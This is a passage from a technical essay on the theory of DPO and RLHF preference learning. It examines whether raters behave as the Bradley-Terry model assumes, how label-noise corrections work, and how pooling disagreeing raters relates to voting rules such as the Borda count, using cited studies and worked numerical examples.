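Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation implicitly assumes the RLHF optimum gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They say DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if this assumption holds. It would fail if the reference policy were bad enough.

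Suppose the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, and the reward gap and β are both 1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by e, which gives the better response a probability of 0.232. The optimum still favours the worse response, so the supposed assumption fails. But the better response has become 2.32 times as likely and the worse one 0.853 times as likely. The difference between the logarithms of these ratios is 1, and σ(1) is 0.731, which is the choice probability in the derivation. This policy also minimises DPO's loss.

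Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already stated the rule for any β. For both DPO and RLHF, the optimal policy's odds of one response over another equal the reference odds times the raters' odds to the power 1/β, whichever response the reference favours.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the substitution in the derivation is valid either way, but argue that the objectives still differ because DPO's loss always rewards a larger margin. In their proof, they raise the margin above the RLHF optimum and find that the loss falls, but they count only the labels in which the better response won. In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.313 to 0.127. The average loss over all labels, including the 27% that went the other way, rises from 0.582 to 0.665. The same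 proof would apply to a 50:50 reference, where their condition holds, so it would imply that DPO and RLHF differ everywhere.

The argument fails even if raters are unanimous, because the RLHF optimum would then never give the worse response either. DPO can overshoot when a dataset only looks unanimous, but that is the problem IPO addresses, and it does not depend on which response the reference model favours.

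Yang and colleagues are right that a falling loss doesn't necessarily make the better response more likely than the worse one. In the example, the policy with the lowest loss still gives the worse response 77% of the time. With a 73% preference, β would have to be below about 0.46 for the better response to become more likely.

Trained models also rank responses much less accurately than the exact optimum would. Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO's accuracy was 42%, or 54% after adjusting for length, whereas the exact optimum would have reached at least 86% on either measure for every β they tried. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, so part of the shortfall on the unadjusted measure reflects length rather than quality.

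Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama 3 8B with β = 0.1. That estimate uses an average reward gap of only 0.02, which would mean raters pick the better response 50.5% of the time. With a more plausible gap of 1, roughly 37% of pairs would still violate the condition if the reference model's log-odds are normally distributed, because those log-odds have a standard deviation of 47. For a pair whose log-odds are one standard deviation below zero, DPO's gradient weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.009 before the better response became more likely than the worse one, so training could easily stall before that point.

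The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a target margin of γ × (1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected)) inside the logistic function. As written, this margin is unusably large for long responses. With the paper's γ of 0.25 and response probabilities of 10^−50, it would be 5 × 10^49, so it was presumably rescaled in the experiments. CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its lead over DPO was only 1.5 points after adjusting for length.

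Yang and colleagues also tested deliberately bad reference models, which they made by fine-tuning on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained each model on the remaining pairs. Length-adjusted win rates were between 15% and 17% for DPO and between 24% and 28% for CPO. These experiments suggest that a stronger push away from a bad reference helps. They don't show that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because they include no RLHF run, and an exact RLHF solution with the same reference and β would stay as close to the bad model as an exact DPO solution.

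## How raters behave compared with what the derivation assumes

The derivation of DPO assumes that a rater assigns a number to each response, adds random error and picks the response with the higher total. Much of the recent evidence about this assumption is indirect, because researchers often study scores, driving videos or AI judges instead of people choosing between two texts.

### Asking the same question twice

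We can test whether a rater has a stable utility by showing her the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test, from a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

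The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will sometimes change their answers. A rater who picks A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. So raters who favour one response in every pair 80% of the time would produce this result without any change in their utilities. The real figure may be a little higher, because a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change. With so few people and pairs, the standard error is at least 5 points, so the gap between 74% and 59% could be chance.

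The researchers trained and tested their own model only on the "much better" answers. This gives cleaner labels, but it changes the probabilities that a proper loss is supposed to recover. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the rater perceives that gap with logistic noise, and she says "much better" when the perceived gap exceeds 1 in either direction. She picks A in 73% of all comparisons, but in 81% of those where she says "much better".

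In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers don't express a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of scores from 0 to 100 for chatbot responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 57% involved no real preference. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't apply to scores in general.

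Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points. The reported average difference across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Even if the other 80% all differed by almost 15 points, the inconsistent 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 on average, while the 44 identical exchanges differed by 35.

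Unstable scores also matter less for DPO than they appear to. If someone scores everything 30 points higher on a good day, her choices between responses stay the same. If raters have no preference about a pair and pick at random, each response wins half the time, which the Bradley-Terry model represents with equal rewards. Collecting those labels wastes money, but they don't train the policy toward a false preference.

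Changes in ratings that depend on how a question is worded are more harmful. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases where one person had scored two prompts with the same meaning. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

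The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be mechanical, though, since an annotator who scores almost everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

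### When a cycle is evidence

Bradley-Terry raters who judge each pair once can produce a cycle that looks irrational, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. With the running example's rewards of 1, 0 and −1, three independent labels form a cycle 12.7% of the time. With three equally good responses, this rises to 25%.

More specifically, the model predicts that a cycle is equally likely in either direction. The cycle above has a probability of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 0.064, and the reverse cycle has a probability of 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, which is also 0.064. This equality holds for any rewards and is equivalent to the rule that odds multiply. Cycles alone therefore don't count against the model, but an excess in one direction or a total above 25% would.

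AI judges allow a cleaner test, because researchers can average over the verdicts a judge might give instead of relying on one. With this approach, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found an intransitivity rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o on one dataset. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was less consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found intransitive judgements from GPT-4 Turbo in all four of its test scenarios, and generally more when the competing models were close in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse, apparently because it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, so its biases determined its verdicts. All these judges are more than two years old, and current ones may well be more consistent.

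*ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train AI judges. This makes sense if a judge's cycles are systematic, but if they come from ordinary noise, removing them distorts the data somewhat. In the running example, the original data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Dropping every cyclic trio raises the rate of A over B from 73% to 76% and that of A over C from 88% to 94%. The filtered data no longer fit the model, because under it the odds multiply, and the new rates for A over B and B over C would imply 91% for A over C.

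### Position and length

The derivation assumes that a choice depends only on the difference between the utilities of the two responses. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists three known biases of AI judges: they are sensitive to the order of the responses, they favour long responses, and they favour their own.

The derivation assumes that a response's utility doesn't depend on where it appears, so order effects violate it. If coming first adds 1 to a response's reward, a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time. If developers randomise the order, equally good responses each win half the time, and a response whose reward is 1 higher wins 69% of the time instead of the 73% expected without the bias. The bias then acts like additional noise. Developers can also ask an AI judge about both orders and average the results, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did in one version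 of its tests.

Neither remedy works for length, because a response's length doesn't depend on where it appears. If a judge adds 1 to the reward for every extra 100 words, its choices still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. No test of the axioms would reveal the bias, and DPO would teach the policy to write longer responses. The same is true of a judge's preference for its own style.

The memory study found a bias of this kind. AI judges and pretrained reward models chose the response that drew on the user's memories much more often than the users themselves did. On 291 pairs where the user had a clear preference, a judge model agreed with the user 59.6% of the time, not much better than always guessing the more common answer. The study's own model, which learned from other users' choices, reached 72.8%. It could probably still improve, because if users repeat a "much better" answer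 74% of the time, they pick their favourite about 85% of the time, and a perfect predictor could match that rate.

### Ties and refusals

In the same study, users said "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons, or 18%. Ties were rarest where preferences were most lopsided. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both responses, users preferred the version without memories by 60% to 31%, with 10% ties. When GPT-5.2 wrote them, users preferred the version with memories by 44% to 35%, with 21% ties. These percentages are averages over many pairs, but they fit the usual view that ties become less common as the difference in utility grows. In a KLST* structure, abstention instead occurs only when the difference is large.

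Zhou and colleagues could reply that a tie is not an abstention. In one of their examples, people choose between two possible keynote speakers with very different profiles. One speaker is clearly preferred overall, but some people decline to choose because they find the two too different to compare. A scale with "about the same" in the middle can't distinguish these people from those who think the speakers equally good. To test the axioms, researchers would need to offer separate buttons for "equal" and "can't compare".

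Bearability, which requires raters to choose between two copies of the same response, looks doubtful even without such a test. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of responses were, and in one round 15 of the 16 ratings of identical pairs were the maximum of 5. People who notice that two responses are identical would presumably say so if they could, instead of picking one.

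### Unequal noise and unreliable labels

Using a single β assumes that raters are equally noisy on every pair. Suppose the better of two responses has a reward 1 higher than the other. Raters might pick it 73% of the time on an easy question, but only 58% of the time on a hard question with the same reward gap and three times as much noise. With β = 1, DPO's ideal margin is 1 for the easy question and 0.33 for the hard one. The policy therefore changes least on questions where raters are least sure, even if a good answer matters most there. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the gap is small or the noise is large. Response times might help, since people tend to take longer over close decisions, but they also take longer over hard questions.

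One response to this problem is to estimate how reliable the labels are. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability η, the probability that her label matches the one she would have given without error. If the policy implies a probability p for the choice she reported, the probability that her label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

For example, if η is 0.8 and the policy gives her choice a probability of only 10%, w is 0.31. Training then gives her label a weight of 0.31 and the reverse label a weight of 0.69. Each annotator's reliability is then updated to the average w of her labels, and the two steps repeat. The procedure raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points. Cao and colleagues prove that it finds the true reliabilities if the policy's probabilities are already exactly right, but training is supposed to produce those probabilities.

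The method also effectively changes the link function. With a reliability of 0.8, the probability of a label for A is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which stays between 20% and 80% however much better or worse A is.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) estimates a separate weight for every comparison, but its theory shows that one label gives little evidence of whether it was reversed. Even if we knew the true rewards, and correct and reversed labels were equally likely beforehand, we would mistake one for the other with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses. For a gap of 1 that is 27%, which is also how often a Bradley-Terry rater picks the worse response without making any error. To find every reversed label among 20,000 comparisons, we would need gaps of about 10.

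In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers deliberately reversed some labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model. PLC-DPO is another 2026 method that corrects labels.

| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
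| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Both methods work well, but I doubt that this is because they find the reversed labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did just as well, although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than they would by chance. A simpler explanation is that both methods stop training from pushing the policy too hard to fit difficult comparisons, whatever makes them difficult. UltraFeedback's own labels also contain mistakes, which could explain part of the gain when no labels were reversed.

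Such methods may also discard real preferences. If raters pick B over A 27% of the time, those labels contradict a policy that has correctly learned to favour A. Giving them less weight makes the preference for A look stronger than it is. The added error can be small. In simulations with no reversed labels, RW-DPO's estimation error was 0.178, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

### What the rater is judging

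So far we have assumed that raters judge the response they are shown. Researchers who study robots and games have tested this assumption more thoroughly than those who study language models. Their raters usually compare two short segments of behaviour. The standard model assumes that the probability of preferring one segment is the logistic function of its total reward minus the other's.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They define a segment's regret as the amount by which its actions fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, this is

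regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that an ideal agent could still collect from a given position.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it finds a treasure five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the treasure, and in the other it takes two steps away. Each segment has a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that raters will choose at random. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first segment and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that raters will pick the first segment 98% of the time.

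Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a more elaborate grid game and found that regret predicted them better than summed rewards did, and also led to better policies. They prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret identifies a reward function with the right optimal policies, which choices based on summed rewards don't always do. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best action, which is less likely when the agent knows more than they do.

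*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) relaxes that assumption. Its rater values a segment by adding the rewards in it to the future reward she expects, even if her expectation is wrong. If she wrongly believes that a short cut leads from the end of the second segment to the treasure in one step, she values that segment at −2 − 1 = −3 and the first at −2 − 3 = −5, so she picks the second 88% of the time. An algorithm that assumes her beliefs are correct would conclude that she likes that end of the grid. Marklund and Van Roy's model learns her expectations separately from her rewards, and they prove that this recovers her actual goals if her choices follow their axioms.

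Raters may also consider the agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. In the paper's model, raters compute regret using the policy they believe the agent will follow after training, instead of an ideal policy.

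They tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Before comparing 15 pairs of videos, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Participants who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The effect was small, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Seeing the crashes might also have made participants more cautious about driving in general, though they also wrote more critically about the car's own skills.

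The theory therefore implies that raters should know what the agent can do, and results from a simulated grid world partly support this. When the agent moved at random half the time, training worked best with simulated raters who knew how often it did so. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, training with raters who wrongly assumed it had perfect control gave an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters who had the right belief.

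Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to change the rater instead of the model. They told people the rewards in a driving game and then encouraged them to judge segments by summed reward or by regret. Showing people the relevant totals and training them to follow one of the models both worked well. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases. Training transferred poorly to a new game, where people's choices no longer followed one of the two models, perhaps because they were tired.

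This resembles Savage's normative use of axioms, in which people correct choices that conflict with rules they accept. It works in a game because the experimenters know the rewards and can compute the right answer, but nobody can compute the regret of a poem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. Such raters consider how the future model should behave as well as how good the response is.

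In ordinary chatbot training, it makes no difference whether raters are modelled as judging by summed reward or by regret. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both segments start from the same state, run to the end and have deterministic transitions. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions. The difference could matter for unfinished work, such as half of a long coding task, and for conversations in which the user's next message is uncertain.

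### Other raters, other losses

Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, starts from regret and trains a policy directly. We can see how it works with the quantities from the DPO derivation. The best score that any policy can achieve on a prompt, after the KL penalty, is β log Z(x). The advantage of a response, which is minus its regret, is its reward minus that score:

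r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

So the policy's log-ratio already measures regret, and nothing has to cancel. Putting the difference between two advantages into the logistic function gives DPO's loss again. For a sequence of actions, the log-ratios of the steps add up. (The original method rewards randomness instead of penalising distance from a reference policy, so it uses log-probabilities.)

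Under the regret model, a poem with an implicit reward of 0.45 is better, relative to what was achievable on its prompt, than a proof with 0.20 on another prompt. The standard derivation doesn't allow that comparison. The loss is the same under both models, so a developer who uses DPO can't tell from the formula which kind of rater it assumes.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws on prospect theory. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more. KTO doesn't need pairs, because raters only mark single responses as desirable or undesirable. Write L for a response's log-ratio and z₀ for the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy, which serves as the reference point. If both labels have equal weight, the loss is

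1 − σ(β(L − z₀)) for a desirable response,

1 − σ(β(z₀ − L)) for an undesirable one.

The choice of reference point makes sense because it means KTO compares a response with what the policy usually produces. For the optimal policy in the running example, A has a log-ratio of 0.450 and the KL divergence is 0.192. The difference, 0.258, equals A's reward of 1 minus the policy's average reward of 0.742.

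However, KTO has the same defect as absolute error when it is used to learn probabilities. Write q for σ(β(L − z₀)) and suppose that 70% of raters find a response desirable. For a fixed reference point and equal weights, the expected loss is again lowest at q = 1. If a developer makes undesirable labels count three times as much, to represent loss aversion, the expected loss becomes 0.7 + 0.2q and is lowest at q = 0. KTO therefore pushes q towards 0 or 1, and the weights determine which. This may suit a developer who wants to follow the majority and ignore occasional bad labels, but it doesn't recover the share of raters who liked the response.

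### Are choices the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether a better model of raters would solve the problem. One objection is that people depart from rational choice systematically, so we can't treat the departures as noise around a true utility. We could try to learn people's biases together with their preferences, but many combinations of the two fit the same choices. For example, a rater who assigns three responses rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and tends to pick the higher reward makes the same choices as one who assigns them −1, 0 and 1 and tends to pick the lower. Preference data can't distinguish these descriptions, so we reject the second only because it is absurd.

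Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or kindness, and may have no settled way to trade one value against another. A single number for each response records the outcome of a judgement but not the reasons for it. They propose instead aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, that the people affected have agreed on.

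I find this more convincing as a criticism of the questions developers ask raters than as a criticism of the loss. Raters could judge which of two responses better meets an agreed standard of honesty, and DPO could learn from their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. But the loss would still require a single scale for honesty, and raters might still be unable to compare a blunt truth with a tactful one.

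Zhou and colleagues mention this critique briefly in their conclusion, where they remark that researchers had proposed alternatives to DPO's normative framework "even before such a full understanding was available". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the single utility scale itself, and Theorem 4.2 still produces one, so a wider choice of link functions and losses doesn't answer their objection. Explicit axioms do make criticism more precise, because someone who thinks that values are incommensurable can now point to the conditions that lead to a single scale and ask raters questions that would test those conditions.

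## Combining raters who disagree

DPO's derivation gives each response a single reward, but most preference datasets pool choices from many people. When those people want different things, the fitted reward is a compromise between them, and the derivation doesn't show that the compromise is a good one.

Suppose response A's utility is 2 higher than response B's for 60% of raters and 4 lower for the other 40%. If all raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second picks it 1.8% of the time. A then wins 53.6% of all comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.14 higher than B's. But its average utility is 0.4 lower than B's, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

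The minority's strong dislike has little effect because a rater can at most reject A every time. Even if the minority thought A worse by 40, A would win 52.8% of comparisons. A small β makes the consequences worse. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response 50%, DPO's ideal policy chooses A 81% of the time. The policy that maximises average utility minus the same KL penalty chooses A 2% of the time.

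In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income US students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

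### A mixture of Bradley-Terry raters

Some reward gap always fits the pooled choices between two responses, but with three responses there may be no rewards that fit, even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Suppose half the raters care only about accuracy and half only about friendliness, and each quality is worth 4 to those who care about it. Response A is accurate and friendly, B is only friendly, and C is neither. Raters who care about accuracy pick A over B 98.2% of the time, and the others choose at random, so A wins 74.1% of the time overall. B also beats C 74.1% of the time. If odds multiplied, A would beat C 89.1% of the time, but both groups prefer A to C by 4, so A wins 98.2% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the same point with another example.

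The weaker axioms of Zhou and colleagues allow other link functions, one of which could fit these three numbers. But the axioms still require a single utility scale, and no such scale can represent the cycles that pooled choices can form.

### Pooled fitting and the Borda count

As the IPO examples showed, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it therefore settles disagreements between raters by a voting rule called the Borda count. The result assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are equally common, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, which ranks responses by the ratio of each response's new probability to its reference probability.

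The proof needs only one equation, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each reward r(y) is zero, so

average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average of p(y over y′),

where both averages run over the responses y′ that raters might compare with y. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. The argument also works for unequal sampling, provided that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution.

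This makes the ranking depend on which responses the developers happened to sample. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose A and B are equally common in the comparisons. If C makes up 2% of the sampled responses, DPO ranks B above A, but if C makes up 4%, it ranks A above B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Raters are almost evenly split between A and B, but A beats C 57% of the time and B beats C only 52% of the time, so more comparisons with C help A. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so an accident of sampling could easily double C's share.

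To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of Democrats, Republicans and others from their answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. A different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking of the options for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. But the Borda ranking agreed with average utility for most questions, often because the groups gave similar answers. The survey answers are also an imperfect stand-in for preferences between chatbot responses, because someone who says she is unlikely to buy an electric car is describing her own plans rather than choosing an answer for everyone.

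The Borda count also favours compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values of the long and short summaries, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average utility, at 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but raters prefer it to each of them 50.3% of the time. The effect on the policy is small here, since DPO's ideal margin for the medium summary is about 0.01 when β is 1. Halpern and colleagues report the argument that favouring compromises avoids responses that a group of raters strongly opposes, and the objection that it can reward blandness.

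Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward fitted to pooled data still ranks responses by average utility if the raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Disagreement then acts like ordinary noise. The condition fails in the 60:40 example, where a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

Raters may also disagree because developers asked them different questions. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of the prompts. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for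 one trained on both.

They then trained models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Ranking responses by the low end of that range penalises those on which the labels conflict. In one version, this reduced the failure rate from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The model did not need data on which question each rater had answered.

### What anonymous choices leave out

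A better loss can't recover average utility from anonymous choices. The 53.6% in the 60:40 example could also come from a population in which everyone thinks A is better by 0.14. Average utility favours B in the example and A in this second population, but both populations choose A 53.6% of the time, so no number of anonymous choices between A and B can distinguish them.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this is impossible for any continuous link function. In one of their proofs, most people are indifferent and the rest have stronger preferences. With a logistic link, if everyone thinks A is better by 1, A wins 73% of comparisons. If 99% of people are indifferent and 1% think A is better by 100, the average is still 1, but A wins only 50.5%. As this minority becomes smaller and its preferences stronger, the choices become impossible to tell from coin flips in a dataset of any fixed size.

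Even two labels from the same rater help distinguish these populations. If raters judged A and B twice, with independent errors, 47% of them would pick A both times in the 60:40 population, compared with 29% in the population where everyone agrees. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people and to correct DPO's choice probabilities accordingly. Raters don't have to repeat a question, because a model can learn from the same person's answers to two different questions.

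The correction is approximate. In the 60:40 example with unlimited data, it gives an average gap of −1.39, while the true gap is −0.4. The sign is right, unlike that of DPO's 0.14. The approximation is better when raters disagree less.

The average gap can be recovered exactly if raters from every group label each comparison. Suppose a panel of three majority raters and two minority raters labels each comparison, and we keep only unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are exp(3 × 2 − 2 × 4) = exp(−2). Dividing the log-odds by five gives the average gap, −0.4. But the panel agrees on only about one in 540 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups of Bradley-Terry raters, any loss of this type that recovers the best policy must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree.

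They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium texts respectively. The trained policy ranked responses in line with average utility 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The comparison was unequal because they kept drawing new labels for each pair until the groups agreed, while DPO had one label per pair. They suggest that it may be more practical to fit a separate reward model for each group, average the rewards, and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO.

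### Which voting axioms fail

Because utilities are hard to recover, some researchers judge the fitted reward by axioms from voting theory that refer only to people's rankings. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) consider two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the rewards follow that ranking.

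If each response can have any reward and all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher. The majority ranking is A, B, C. But A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest reward. This seems reasonable, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 40% of raters rank A last.

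Violating Pareto optimality is harder to defend. Ge and colleagues show that it can happen with any convex loss, apart from some degenerate ones, when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. For example, suppose 60% of raters value a response at its first feature plus three times its second, and the other 40% value it at minus its first feature. Responses A, B, C and D have features (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.005). Everyone prefers D to C, but the best Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about 0.19 and 0.13, which puts D below C.

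The two weights have to fit all six comparisons. The comparison between C and D affects the loss far less than those with A and B, because C and D are almost identical. D's reward is only 0.001 too low, so the mistake would hardly affect a policy. If D's features were ten times as large, the fit would rank D above C. So the theorem shows that a violation is possible, not that violations are common or large.

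The published proof also contains a mistake, which Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say can be corrected. The proof assigns weights of (1, 1) to the majority, but with those weights the majority would disagree with the minority about the pair on which all raters are supposed to agree. A large enough second weight fixes this.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy show that weighted sums of features satisfy it under idealised conditions, where comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount. They apply the axiom to written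 principles instead of people, since a large group of raters will rarely be unanimous. For example, a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another should not get a higher reward.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater's choice probability is σ(k × difference in utility), with the same k for everyone. (They call this constant β, but it isn't the β in DPO's loss.)

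The 60:40 example fits this model with k = 4. The majority gives A a utility of 0.5 and B a utility of 0, while the minority gives A 0 and B 1. The average utilities are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

If each rater supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

which is 2.07 for k = 4. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that gives one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority gives the special response 0 and everything else the same tiny utility. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50:50, so no method can tell which response is special. Yet for k = 4 its average utility is 2.07 times that of any other.

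Without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is above this minimum and at most its square, which is 4.30 for k = 4. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues give an example with a third response, C, that is very common in the comparisons but that the reference policy almost never gives. The rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C, but the policy can't move far enough to use C, so it has to choose between A and B. The proof depends on this mismatch, and they leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

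These ratios depend on where utility is zero, which we can't infer from choices. Adding 0.5 to both of the majority's utilities in the 60:40 example changes nobody's choices but reduces the ratio from 1.33 to 1.17.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Even if every rater is consistent, a group's majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose raters always pick the response they rank higher.

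| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

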